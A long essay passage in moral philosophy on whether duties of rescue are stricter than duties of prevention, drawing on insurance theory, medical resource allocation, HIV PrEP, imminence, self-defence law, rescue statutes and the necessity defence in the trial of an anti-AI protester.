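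This only weakly supports the inference. Clustering in time also hurt herders who had no partners, so a failure of mutual help cannot be the whole explanation. A typical cluster contained only a dozen or so disasters, which left most herders unharmed. More relevantly, herders did better when some of their partners were farther away. After an earthquake, a village can get help from other villages, but a danger to everyone leaves no unaffected people to help.

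Commercial insurance has the same weakness. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, list many independent exposures among the features that make a risk insurable. They consider disasters such as war, widespread bioterrorism and some risks from advanced AI "all but uninsurable" in conventional private markets because the losses are so large and correlated. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic, an AI developer, has warned investors of a catastrophe that could exceed insurers' capacity. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) notes that governments have traditionally acted as insurers of last resort. But after human extinction there would be no government to pay compensation and no one to receive it.

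In *An insurance theory of our pandemic obligations*, Sterri applies the model to pandemics. He argues that since everyone is vulnerable, everyone can expect to benefit from norms that give priority to solving the pandemic, even though the resulting duties are very demanding. He thinks this explains why it is not unfair for the young to bear burdens to protect the old. A pandemic can threaten everyone without disabling everyone at once, so some people can still help. Much of that help consists of preventing infections, which suggests that the model can already justify some prevention.

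On the insurance view, people also have reason to pay in advance for protection that nobody could supply afterwards. If it is worth paying an expected $3 for a rescue norm that removes a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, it is worth paying $3 towards a levee that removes the same risk. Insurers sometimes act on similar reasoning. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which takes nuclear power as a precedent for AI, describes insurers funding safety research and pressing for stricter regulation. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI companies could form a jointly owned insurer, which would help pay for safety research that companies underfund when each can rely on the others to fund it. But an insurer can lose only what it has, so a disaster that kills everyone costs it no more than one that bankrupts it, even though its policyholders would lose much more.

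Prevention is not an emergency duty on Sterri and Moen's model. People can plan a levee years ahead and pay for it through taxes, so they don't need a norm that makes bystanders drop what they are doing. If someone's neighbours are already building a levee and he refuses to contribute, he free-rides on them, much as a bystander who does nothing free-rides on other rescuers. But if nobody has started building, there is no scheme for him to free-ride on, and under the model he has at most a reason to help set one up.

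## The view that the distinction has no moral basis

Miller, Igneski, Frick, and Sterri and Moen all try to explain why we owe something special to the child in the pond. Other philosophers deny that we do. They think rescue and prevention differ only in features that stir our feelings or happen to accompany something important, and that none of these features has moral weight of its own.

### Distance and conspicuous need

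Singer's case against distance rests on impartiality. In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) wrote that as far as he knew nobody had disputed his claim that distance in itself makes no moral difference. Kamm does dispute it, but most of Singer's critics appeal instead to something that usually comes with distance. Singer accepts that we may be less certain that help will reach a distant person or do him any good, and that this can change what we ought to do. But this makes certainty the relevant factor, and it can favour the distant person. A donor who has good evidence about a net programme abroad and none about a shelter in the next street has a reason to prefer the nets.

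Impartiality also seems to count against giving priority to identified people. We may not yet know who will die of a disease, but the death will be just as bad for that person.

Anyone who rejects the distinction should also explain why nearly everybody draws it. In his original essay, Singer cites the philosopher J. O. Urmson's suggestion that strict duties prohibit behaviour that would make living together intolerable. A society can't tolerate members who kill and steal, but it can get along if its members ignore a famine abroad. Singer thinks this may explain where the line between duty and charity came from but doesn't justify it, because morality requires us to look beyond our own society. Urmson's suggestion explains why people see helping foreigners as less of a duty better than it explains why they see prevention that way. A society has good reason to want its members to fence its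 ponds, yet people condemn a man who won't contribute to the fence far less than one who walks past a drowning child.

Unger explains both by suggesting that we respond to need when it is conspicuous, whether or not it is great. In one of his cases, you own a vintage Mercedes, your only luxury, restored to perfect condition. On a country road you meet a man who has gashed his leg on barbed wire while trespassing to watch birds. His life isn't in danger, but he will lose the leg unless you drive him to a hospital fifty miles away, and his blood would do more than $5,000 of damage to the upholstery. You drive off, and he loses the leg. In the other case, UNICEF sends you an appeal, and you throw it away, though you correctly believe that over thirty more children will soon die unless you post a cheque for $100.

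Most people condemn the driver but judge the person who ignores the letter leniently. Yet the donation requested is a fiftieth of the cost of the upholstery, the children will lose their lives rather than a leg, and unlike the trespasser, they did nothing to cause their situation. Unger greatly underestimated the cost of saving a life, since GiveWell's grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo works out at roughly $4,100 per death averted. Even at that price, the cost of the upholstery would be enough to save a child's life.

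Unger's position, which he calls Liberationism, is that our reactions to particular cases often fail to reflect our basic values, while Preservationists think they generally do reflect them. A Preservationist will answer that the two cases differ in more than how conspicuous the need is. The wounded man is close by, he speaks to the driver, and nobody else will come along until the next day. Unger considers such differences separately and finds that none of them matters much. But a feature that makes no difference alone may make one in combination with others. A spark and a gas leak can cause an explosion together though neither does alone, so testing them separately would miss their joint effect. This is a gap in Unger's method, but anyone who raises it still has to say which combination matters and why.

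Showing that two judgements are inconsistent also doesn't show which one to give up. Someone could decide that the driver did nothing very wrong. Few people will, and Unger's argument depends on that. He wants us to trust our reaction to the Mercedes case and distrust our reaction to the envelope.

### Why deontologists can accept this

Deontologists can accept Singer's principle, though Singer is a utilitarian and readers often take his conclusion to be utilitarian too. The principle requires us to prevent bad things only when we can do so without "doing something that is wrong in itself", so it is compatible with forbidding a surgeon to kill one patient to save five. Singer also quotes Thomas Aquinas, who was not a consequentialist, as holding that whatever a man has in superabundance is owed by natural right to the poor. Unger goes further than Singer's principle, arguing that we may lie,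 cheat and steal to relieve distant suffering. A deontologist can reject that and still agree that the children's need counts for at least as much as the trespasser's.

The loss of freedom may be harder to accept. Singer concludes that, as the world is, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering, which leaves little of the freedom that deontologists allow for personal projects. Theron Pummer tries to keep this freedom without restoring the distinction. Igneski, reviewing Pummer's 2023 book *The Rules of Rescue*, notes that he quickly dismisses act consequentialism because it allows neither such permissions nor constraints.

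Pummer holds that a stranger's need gives us a reason to help, and that we are required to help unless something else makes it permissible not to. A large enough sacrifice by the helper can do that, and so can her interest in deciding how to live. Suppose three strangers are in a burning building, two in one room and one in another. You can reach only one of the rooms, and you will lose a hand if you go in. You may stay outside, but if you go in, you may not choose the room with one person, because saving two would require no greater sacrifice. Similarly, a donor may be free to keep her money, but if she gives it to a charity that will save one life when another would have saved two, she needs some further justification, such as a personal tie. Oddly, a person can then act permissibly by giving nothing and wrongly by giving something, although we may still think better of the one who gave.

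The same permissions apply near and far. If you passed a drowning child every hour, you could not save them all and keep a life of your own, so you may sometimes walk on, though not always. Opportunities to save distant people come at least as often. Pummer concludes that over their lives many people must give no less help than they would have given as effective altruists, meaning people who try to do as much good as possible with the time and money they give. Another reviewer of *The Rules of Rescue* remarks that Pummer defends both demanding requirements and extensive freedoms, when one might expect such a book to defend only one of them. On an account like his, a bednet donor has more latitude than the passer-by because the opportunities to give never run out, not because the children are far away or still healthy.

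Igneski thinks Pummer's explanations will have limited value for readers who don't share his reactions to stylised cases. That should worry anyone who, like Unger, distrusts such reactions. One answer is that the three strangers in the building are equally conspicuous, so the vividness of their need can't distort the comparison between them.

### Victims whom nobody could ever identify

Another deontological objection is that a duty to help must be a duty to somebody in particular. Hare's *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012) begins with such duties. If I feed you contaminated meat, ignore your SOS or steal your belongings, I do wrong and you are the person I wrong. But Hare says only that morality is interpersonal in *some* cases, and merely statistical people are harder to fit into this pattern.

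Suppose a lower speed limit would cut road deaths in a region of a million drivers from 100 a year to 60. It would also change the timing of every journey, so different people would crash. Each of the 100 people who die under the old limit could complain that she would almost certainly have lived under the new one, but each of the 60 who die under the new limit could make the same complaint about the old one. The complaints are equally strong and differ only in number. Nobody can identify the 40 people whom the lower limit saved, because there may be no fact about who they are.

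It would be very hard to believe that the region therefore has no duty to lower the limit. Someone who thinks that we owe every duty to a particular person could say that we owe each driver a lower risk, here 60 in a million instead of 100. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, gives a reason to think that such small individual benefits can justify large-scale action. It is fine to act in one person's expected interests when we deal with her alone, and dealing with a group may consist of many dealings with individuals. If it would be right to lower one driver's risk when nobody else was involved, it is right to do so for all drivers at once. Hare concludes that we should do what is in everybody's expected interests.

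This answers the objection that prevention benefits nobody in particular. It doesn't settle whether a hospital should treat Daniels's patient Alice or protect the five others, because neither option is best for everybody.

### The rule of rescue in medicine

Health services have to make that choice anyway, since money spent on transplants cannot be spent on vaccines. The medical ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" in 1986, in a paper called *Bentham in a Box*. According to *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*, Jonsen had contributed to assessments of new medical technology. He saw that decision-makers were willing to judge treatments by efficiency when they would improve lives, but not when they would save them. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, about the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, quotes his comparison of artificial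 hearts to the ropes we throw to the drowning and the teams we send to search for people lost in the snow. Jonsen called the rule a "deontological imperative", but he worried that it was growing into a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational".

Events in Oregon soon showed how strong the impulse to rescue people in present peril was. In 1987 a seven-year-old with leukaemia, Coby Howard, died after Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, refused to pay for a bone-marrow transplant. Television covered the case widely, and it caused an outcry. Officials later ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness alone, but they had to reorder the list substantially because they and the public wanted life-saving treatments such as appendectomies to come before more cost-effective ones. But the legislature eventually chose to extend cover to many people rather than pay for expensive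 procedures for a few.

Writers disagree about what the rule requires. *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment* uses a definition that requires us to rescue identifiable people in immediate peril "regardless of cost". Since doctors can't be sure who will survive, a service that aimed to avoid every preventable death would have to offer a trial of intensive care to every critically ill patient. *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* takes a milder version from Dan Brock, which applies only when the burden or risk to the rescuer is reasonable and is close to the ordinary duty of rescue. *Expensive care?* reports that a significant proportion of intensive-care doctors and nurses in the United States seem to endorse the rule.

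Rulli and Millum argue that the rule is indefensible as a moral principle, because nobody has found a meaning of "identifiable" that justifies it. If a victim is identifiable only when the rescuer knows who she is, the rule doesn't cover a drowning stranger. If he only needs to be able to single her out or be physically close to her, the rule covers more than its supporters want. Visitors to Calcutta can single out the malnourished children in front of them, yet most people regard giving to those children as charity. Rulli and Millum suspect bioethicists mean that we see the victim as an individual and not as one among many. But this only means that her need is salient, which may depend on a moving story or gruesome symptoms. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* also rejects identifiability, though it calls it the most popular defence of the rule. It repeats McKie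 and Richardson's question of why people "lucky enough or manipulative enough to attract media attention" should have a special claim.

The Calcutta example is less persuasive than the rest of the argument because the visitors may be wrong about what they owe. Rulli and Millum also set aside the rule's preference for saving a few lives over providing smaller benefits to many people. A contractualist such as Frick could give up identifiability and still put the dying patient first because she has the most to lose.

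Rulli and Millum propose replacing the rule with an institutional duty of easy rescue. A health service has obligations to everyone it covers, so it must stop spending on one patient when this becomes unfair to the others. It gives priority to people in greater need, whether or not anyone has heard of them. They add that many emergencies exist only because institutions have failed at prevention. They take the big differences in childhood vaccination rates between Indian states as a sign that many children miss life-saving vaccines because their state institutions are unjust. Researchers who cannot afford to fly a patient out of Mali for heart surgery can still campaign for better hospitals there.

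### HIV drugs for treatment or prevention

The conflict is unusually direct with HIV, because the drugs that keep patients alive also protect people who haven't caught the virus. Doctors call this preventive use pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP. Wainberg (2012), in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis against HIV*, reports that in a trial among gay men PrEP gave 44% protection overall and 92% among those who took the drugs as directed. The first concern he lists is that PrEP might deprive people who already have HIV of the same drugs.

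Ruth Macklin and Ethan Cowan considered that problem in the same year. They assumed that money was limited and that there weren't enough drugs even for people living with HIV. After reviewing several principles of public health policy, they concluded that it would be unethical to let patients with treatable AIDS get worse and die to free their medicines for prevention, even if the dying received supportive care. There is also a preventive argument for treating patients first. *HIV treatment for prevention* cites growing evidence that treatment itself reduces transmission, and urges every effort to treat all patients who need it on clinical grounds.

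Hankins, Macklin and Warren (2015), in *Translating PrEP effectiveness into public health impact*, argue for giving PrEP to selected groups. By then two European trials had found that it cut HIV infections by 86%. The lowest annual price of tenofovir, one of the drugs used, had fallen from $48 to $26 between 2013 and 2014, and anyone who avoids infection avoids a lifetime of treatment. They propose starting with people at the highest risk, such as sex workers, men who have sex with men, people who inject drugs, and young women in southern Africa. Protecting people with wide sexual networks slows the epidemic, and many of those at greatest risk are among the most stigmatised. PrEP for young women in southern Africa can be good value even when it uses the same drug as treatment, especially where finding infected people and getting them into treatment is expensive.

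Macklin worked on both papers, which don't flatly contradict each other. The later paper warns that PrEP may draw money away from early treatment, and says that paying for it before everyone has access to treatment needs careful thought in each country. How far the two positions conflict depends on how many infections the drug prevents per year of use. At a yearly infection risk of 3%, for example, preventing one infection takes 1/(0.86 × 0.03), or about 39, person-years of PrEP. The table assumes that tenofovir alone gives 86% protection, but the trials that found this figure used a two-drug pill.

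| Yearly risk without PrEP | Years of PrEP per infection averted | Cost of tenofovir at $26 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 116 | About $3,000 |
| 3% | 39 | About $1,000 |
| 6% | 19 | About $500 |
| 9% | 13 | About $340 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that a year's supply of drugs would keep one dying patient alive for a year, and that a person who catches HIV and never gets treatment loses thirty years of life. At a 3% risk, the 39 years of drugs would give patients 39 years of life, while using them for PrEP would prevent one infection and save only 30. At a 6% risk, the 19 years of drugs would give patients 19 years, while PrEP would still save 30. The two uses save the same number of years at a risk of just under 4%. Below that, someone who simply counts years of life agrees with Macklin and Cowan and needs no special duty of rescue. Above it, putting treatment first saves fewer years of life,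 and anyone who still insists on it needs an argument like Frick's. These figures leave out other factors, including the other drugs that patients need and the further infections that either use would prevent.

Hankins and colleagues also apply a principle of urgent need to people who are not infected. They think the uninfected partner of someone with HIV should have priority for PrEP if treatment has not suppressed the virus, because every sexual act carries a risk. If that counts as urgent need, urgency doesn't always favour treatment over prevention.

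Others doubt that the choice is as stark as it looks. *Beyond "getting drugs into bodies"* takes the worry about lost treatment seriously but traces it to the dismal way institutions fund HIV prevention in many places. *Pre-exposure prophylaxis in Southern Africa* holds that PrEP raises no new ethical issues and that ordinary ethical frameworks can deal with the existing ones. Later in 2015, the World Health Organization recommended treatment for everyone living with HIV and PrEP for people at substantial risk. This set a goal for countries but didn't settle who should get the drugs first while supplies were short.

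### Proxies in rules that people can follow

Defenders of the distinction can grant nearly all of this and still keep a rule that favours rescue. A feature with no moral weight of its own may be a good sign that something important is usually present. Miller already treats closeness this way, as a sign of special vulnerability. A bystander with thirty seconds to decide can see that a child is drowning in front of him, but he can't work out what the price of his ruined clothes would achieve elsewhere. He will probably make fewer mistakes by following a rule of saving whoever is in danger in front of him than by trying to do the most good.

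Rulli and Millum accept something similar for professionals. Firefighters shouldn't have to check a budget before answering each call, because society should have made that decision already. On their view, Oregon might have been justified in refusing to pay for bone-marrow transplants even if a doctor was justified in arguing for one for a patient like Coby Howard.

Singer discusses an older argument of this type, which he finds in Urmson and Henry Sidgwick. It holds that if we tell people they must both refrain from murder and give away everything they don't really need, they may do neither, so it may be safer to forbid murder and merely praise giving. Singer replies that what people are likely to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. Where a rich man who gives 5% of his income counts as most generous, a proposal that everyone give half will sound absurd, but in a more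 equal society it might sound ungenerous. He adds that the argument concerns only what we should require of others, not what we ourselves ought to do.

That last point is also a problem for the proxy defence. Someone who knows that his gift to a net programme will do more good than a rescue can't learn much from a rule of thumb about which usually does more. A defender can repeat Sterri and Moen's advice to keep to the rule anyway, since people misjudge consequences in their own favour. This is good advice for a bystander at a pond, but it is much less relevant to a health ministry, which has months to compare transplants with vaccines and may have good evidence about both. If its officials still pay more to save a life by transplant than by vaccine, they can't justify it by citing the bystander's lack of time.

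## Whether it matters that the harm is close in time

A child drowning in a pond will die within minutes, so a bystander has no time to compare charities. Many people think this closeness in time also makes the bystander's duty stricter than that of someone who could prevent a death years from now. Miller's theory requires an immediate threat, and Sterri and Moen limit emergency norms to dangers that need a response at once. But people call dangers "imminent" for several reasons, not all of which concern how soon the harm will come.

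### Four things that "imminent" can mean

In the strict sense, an imminent harm is one that will happen very soon. People also use the word when somebody must act now, even if the harm would come much later. For example, a doctor urgently vaccinates a patient the day after a rabid dog bites him, though symptoms may be two months away. Sometimes the word means mainly that the harm is nearly certain, as when an engineer calls the failure of a cracked bridge imminent but won't name a date. And sometimes it means that nobody else will be able to help later.

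The need to act now and the lack of later help usually go together, but either can occur without the other. A repair may be possible only today, even though someone could still move the victims out of the way next year. Or only one person may be able to help the victims, but have ten years to do it.

Suppose a surveyor on her day off walks past a dam above a village of 200 people. She sees that it will burst in ten minutes unless she opens a spillway by hand, which would make her miss her train home. Now suppose instead that the dam will burst in ten years unless she seals a crack this afternoon, which would make her miss the same train. Workers have drained the reservoir for the day, exposing the crack, but tonight the water will cover it for good. No warning will ever persuade anyone to repair the dam or leave the village. Further versions change one or more of the other features.

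| Version | Harm is soon | Someone must act now | Near-certain if nobody acts | Nobody else can help later | Must she miss her train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts in ten minutes, only she can open the spillway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bursts in ten years, only she can repair it, only today | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bursts in ten minutes, but a keeper will open the spillway in two | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
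| Bursts in ten years, only she can repair it, on any day | No | No | Yes | Yes | No, but she must come back |
| Bursts in ten years, repair possible only today, villagers could move later | No | Yes | Yes | No | Less clear |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of bursting in ten years, only she can repair it, only today | No | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed |

It is very hard to believe that she may catch her train in the second version and leave 200 people to drown because they will drown in ten years rather than ten minutes. In the keeper's version, the harm is as close in time as in the first, yet she may walk on because someone else is about to prevent it.

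Her duty is strict because the villagers will almost certainly die without her help and nobody else can help them later. The need to act now determines when she must do it. If she could make the repair on any day in the next ten years, she could catch her train today, but it would be terrible of her to let all ten years pass without making it. If the villagers could move away later, her repair would be more certain to save their homes than their lives, so she would have a weaker reason to stay.

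The more certain a harm is, the stronger the reason to prevent it. If the chance of bursting is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of deaths is 0.2 in a village of 200 and 200 in a city of 200,000. Anyone who adds up the residents' risks will think the surveyor has far more reason to protect the city. On Frick's view, each resident's claim is equally strong in both places, though even a small claim may outweigh the inconvenience of missing a train.

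Imminence seems important partly because it usually accompanies these other features. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that somebody else will find the crack and repair it. The chance that it goes unrepaired for ten years is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Over ten minutes, the chance of outside help is close to zero. Someone who leaves a slow danger to others is therefore often making a reasonable bet, but the ten-year version of the case rules out outside help by stipulation.

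A critic may doubt that readers can imagine being certain about a flood ten years away. But if readers unconsciously assume that something will save the villagers, the surveyor's duty should seem weaker than it is, and it still seems strict. The more serious worry is that readers picture the villagers drowning in front of her and forget the delay.

Timing can also change how much a victim loses. A forty-year-old villager who would otherwise live to eighty loses forty years if the dam bursts today and thirty if it bursts in ten years. If the surveyor could save only one of two villages, this would be a reason to save the one in danger today. But the reason is the size of the loss, and it doesn't apply to children who are not yet born, because a six-year-old who drowns in ten years loses as much as one who drowns today.

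### Whether later harms count for less

Economists often give future benefits and harms less weight because these are uncertain, or because people may be richer by then. Pure time preference means giving them less weight merely because they come later. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and most philosophers who have written on it since agree.

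Pure time preference would also poorly explain the difference between rescue and prevention. At 1% a year, a death in ten years counts for about 0.91 of a death today, which is far too small a gap to turn a strict duty into an optional one. For it to count for half, the rate would have to be about 7.2% a year. At that rate the weight halves every decade, so one death today would outweigh a thousand trillion deaths in five hundred years. A rate that started high and then fell would avoid this result, but its defender would have to explain why the first decade is special.

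Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. He thinks it makes no moral difference that the child doesn't exist when the glass is left. A deontologist could reply that this is a case of harming, and that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. But suppose a walker finds glass that somebody else dropped and could pick it up in a moment. If nobody else will remove it, it is still hard to see why it should matter whether a child would step on it tomorrow or in a century.

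Andreas Mogensen offers a more promising defence of discounting in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive δ?* (2022), where δ is the rate of pure time preference. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and Mogensen asks whether a generation may similarly give more weight to the generations closest to it. He calls this discounting for kinship. He answers Parfit's objections to the idea but finds several apparent limitations, which he argues mostly disappear when the global community as a whole makes the decision, as with climate change.

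On this view, a death in 2500 is no less bad than a death today, but people alive now may have stronger reasons to care about those nearest to them. That could matter a great deal for policies that affect distant centuries, but it doesn't explain why the dam should be treated differently from the pond. Most of the people who would drown in ten years already live in the village, and the surveyor isn't related to any of them. The child in the pond is usually a stranger too, so partiality can't be why the passer-by has to save him.

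### The comparison with self-defence

Criminal lawyers have a similar dispute, because the law has traditionally allowed people to use force in self-defence only against an imminent attack. Paul Robinson, an American legal scholar, imagined a captor who announces that he will kill his prisoner in a week. The captor brings food each morning, and the prisoner could kill him then and escape. If the prisoner has to wait until the attack is imminent, he will probably die.

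In *State v. Norman* (1989), the Supreme Court of North Carolina applied the imminence requirement strictly. Judy Norman had shot her husband in his sleep after years of severe abuse, and the court held that she was not entitled to have the jury consider self-defence, because she faced no imminent threat. Richard Rosen, writing about such cases in 1993, argued that imminence matters only as a sign that force is necessary. An attack that is about to happen usually leaves no alternative, while a threat to attack next week leaves time to run away or call the police. Rosen thought that when imminence and necessity conflict, necessity should determine whether force is justified.

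Kimberly Ferzan replied in 2004 that imminence is more than a stand-in for necessity. It helps identify an aggressor, someone who has begun to attack rather than someone who might. Without an imminence requirement, people could be justified in killing others over what they expected those others to do.

Whichever side is right about self-defence, Rosen's argument works better for rescue. The surveyor can seal the crack without hurting anybody, and the danger comes from a dam rather than a person who might change their mind. Ferzan's reason for waiting therefore doesn't apply to the surveyor. It becomes relevant again when a rescuer has to coerce someone or break into their property, since that person may be innocent, or the rescuer may be wrong about the danger.

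### Strict duties before anyone is in danger

Some duties apply before any peril exists. A common objection to a demanding duty of beneficence is that it would make people abandon projects around which they have built their lives. In *Prospective Duties and the Demands of Beneficence* (2018), Chiara Cordelli argues that people who will have to help have prospective duties, meaning duties to plan ahead so that they can meet later demands without unreasonable sacrifice. For instance, someone about to buy a house so expensive that he will have nothing left to give can't ignore the effect on his ability to help. Miller accepts a modest duty of this kind when he says that we may have to learn basic first aid.

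Rulli and Wendler consider the person who may need rescuing. In 2011 an earthquake near Japan sent a tsunami across the Pacific, and officials warned surfers in California to stay out of the water. In Rulli and Wendler's version, an extreme surfer, Emily, goes in anyway. If she gets into trouble, the Coast Guard or firefighters will have to risk their lives for her. Rulli and Wendler think she does wrong by going in, whether or not she needs help.

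They list six conditions that are together enough to create a duty to take rescue precautions:

- Other people would have a moral duty to rescue the person, and are reasonably likely to do it.
- She is likely to need rescuing.
- The rescue could impose great burdens on them.
- She could reduce the risk or the burdens at little cost to herself.
- She knows or should know this.
- Nobody else is responsible for her being in that position.

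The burden can be financial rather than a risk of death. Helicopter searches for lost hikers can cost $3,400 an hour, and one official put the cost of a rescue at up to $50,000, so a hiker entering dangerous country may have to carry a GPS device. Rulli and Wendler also apply the argument to health insurance. They think some uninsured people have a moral duty to buy it, since American clinicians must provide emergency care whether or not a patient can pay.

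The requirement that the rescuers have a duty is more doubtful. Rulli and Wendler imagine superheroes who reliably save base jumpers, people who parachute off cliffs and buildings, though they have no duty to. They conclude that the jumpers don't treat the superheroes unfairly by taking no precautions, because the help is a gift. Yet if a jumper could spare a volunteer rescuer serious danger by carrying a torch, leaving it at home seems inconsiderate at best, and arguably wrong.

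Emily has a strict duty while everyone is still safe on the beach, so a strict duty doesn't require present peril. But her duty arises from the burdens she herself would impose on others, so it doesn't explain why the surveyor should repair somebody else's dam. Explaining that requires the broader principle Rulli and Wendler appeal to, that we should give priority to relieving others of severe burdens when we can do so with little burden to ourselves. They note that the same principle supports the duty of rescue, and it doesn't depend on how soon the harm would occur. It would also be odd if a person had to learn to swim in case a child fell into the pond, but could refuse to spend five minutes mending the fence.

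Negligence law can require people to prevent harm that isn't close in time. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, someone with a duty of care is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a dam's owner could spend $1 million on a repair that removes a 1% chance of a $500 million flood, the expected loss is $5 million, so the owner should pay for the repair whether or not the flood is imminent. However, as Rulli and Wendler point out, the test presupposes a duty of care and doesn't show who has one.

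### Rescue statutes

Most people who pass a stranger in danger have no duty to help under English or American common law. Freeman explains in *Criminal Liability and the Duty to Aid the Distressed* that a passer-by generally commits no offence by leaving a stranger to die, even if he could help without risk or inconvenience. The exceptions cover special relationships, such as parent and young child or lifeguard and swimmer.

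The nineteenth-century politician Thomas Macaulay defended this approach in his notes on a penal code for India. He gives the example of a man who doesn't tell a traveller that a river is too swollen to cross, and the traveller drowns. Macaulay would call this murder if the man was a hired guide or an official posted there to warn people, but not if the traveller had no claim on him except that of humanity. Freeman replies that this only restates the existing law. The example is also hard to classify as either rescue or prevention, because the traveller needs the warning before he enters the water. Freeman's question covers people who are "about to be" in distress as well as those who already are.

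Some places legally require strangers to help. Vermont's statute (title 12, section 519) requires people to give reasonable assistance to anyone exposed to grave physical harm if they can do so without danger to themselves. The duty doesn't apply if others are already helping, and the maximum fine is $100. Section 323c of Germany's criminal code sets a penalty of up to a year in prison for failing to give necessary and reasonable help in an accident, a common danger or an emergency.

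Neither provision specifies how soon the harm must occur. But German courts generally understand an accident as a sudden event that brings or threatens serious danger, and "exposed" most naturally describes someone already at risk. A surveyor who ignored the ten-year crack would probably escape punishment under both laws. This is weak evidence that she has no moral duty, because legislators have practical reasons to keep such offences narrow. A court can usually establish who stood by while a man drowned, but would struggle to list everyone who might have prevented a death ten years later.

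### California's necessity defence

Courts also have to decide when someone may commit an offence to prevent a harm. California's necessity defence covers some of these cases, and a state appeal court restated its limits on 30 April 2026 in *People v. Hsiung*. The defendant had co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group whose members enter farms without permission and sometimes remove animals. In 2023 a jury convicted him of trespass and conspiracy over actions at a chicken farm and a duck farm.

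Simpson, in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, reports the court's view that the defence requires an emergency, a threat of physical harm and no lawful alternative. The court rejected the defence as a matter of law. The activists had taken legal advice, hired a vet to assess footage and trained groups of participants well before they went in, which undermined the claim that they were responding to an emergency. They also had a lawful alternative, since a California statute lets private citizens seek official action against animal cruelty, and there was no evidence that the defendant had tried it.

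Whether someone planned an act is an imperfect test of whether it was necessary. If the surveyor learned a week ahead that workers would drain the reservoir for one day, she could plan every step of a break-in and still have no other way to save the village. Planning counts against a defendant mainly because someone with time to plan usually has time to ask the authorities for help. But the court treats the emergency as a separate requirement, so proving that the authorities would do nothing might not be enough.

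The defendant also argued that the jury should have been able to consider whether he honestly but mistakenly believed that necessity made his conduct lawful. The court agreed and reversed two of his convictions. Such a belief can defeat a charge that requires specific intent, like trespass with intent to interfere with a business, but not the simpler charge of refusing to leave private property. The court therefore upheld his conviction on that charge.

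### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Activists had meanwhile tried to extend the necessity defence to AI. Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent international ban on developing AI that it believes could cause human extinction. Before an earlier trial of two other members, the group announced that it would use the defence because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone".

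On 22 February 2025, members chained and padlocked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than forty years, was among them. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chains.

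Kaufmyn planned to argue necessity. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, her lawyer had subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly to support that defence. A court quashed the subpoena, but Kaufmyn hoped to have it reissued if the judge allowed the defence. In June 2026 a jury convicted her on four misdemeanour counts, including unlawful assembly and trespass with intent to interfere with a business, Local News Matters reported.

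Kaufmyn's lawyer said at a later press conference, covered in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed one count, interfering with a business, on First Amendment grounds. She received a fourteen-day sentence and would serve seven days. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against AI.

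Neither the District Attorney's statement nor Gazetteer SF's account of the sentence records what Begert ruled on necessity, or why. The verdict doesn't show what the ruling was, because a jury may convict either after rejecting the defence or without being allowed to consider it. In another Direct Action Everywhere case, over chickens taken from a poultry plant, KQED reported that the defence was barred before trial. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) describes Kaufmyn's jury as unconvinced that her fears justified breaking the law, but this could be a loose description of the verdict. The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified as an expert for her, but this doesn't show that the jury could consider necessity, since evidence about the danger might also bear on her intent.

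Her public statements do show how the four meanings of "imminent" can get mixed up. In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, her co-defendant Guido Reichstadter claims a right to stop "an imminent threat to our lives". Kaufmyn speaks of a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years", which is neither very soon nor nearly certain. Reichstadter also compares humanity to people being pushed towards a cliff whose edge nobody can see. He argues that people must act now because the last chance to prevent a catastrophe may come well before it does.

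The ten-year dam shows that this kind of argument can be sound. But sealing the crack saves the village, while a chain on OpenAI's doors had little chance of stopping anything. The offices were closed because it was a Saturday, and the police soon cut the chain. The protest could more plausibly work by attracting attention, and Reichstadter said that the blockades had done so around the world. The protesters could have sought attention lawfully from the sidewalk, although perhaps they would have received less of it. Under the requirements in *Hsiung*, Kaufmyn would therefore have struggled to show both an emergency and the lack of a lawful alternative, however serious the danger from AI may be.

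### Why a legal excuse is not a duty

A successful necessity defence would have spared Kaufmyn punishment for blocking the doors, but it would not have shown that she had a duty to block them. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin to survive, but he doesn't wrong the owner if he decides to stay outside. Conversely, the surveyor may have a strict duty to repair the dam without needing any legal excuse, because sealing a crack need not be an offence.

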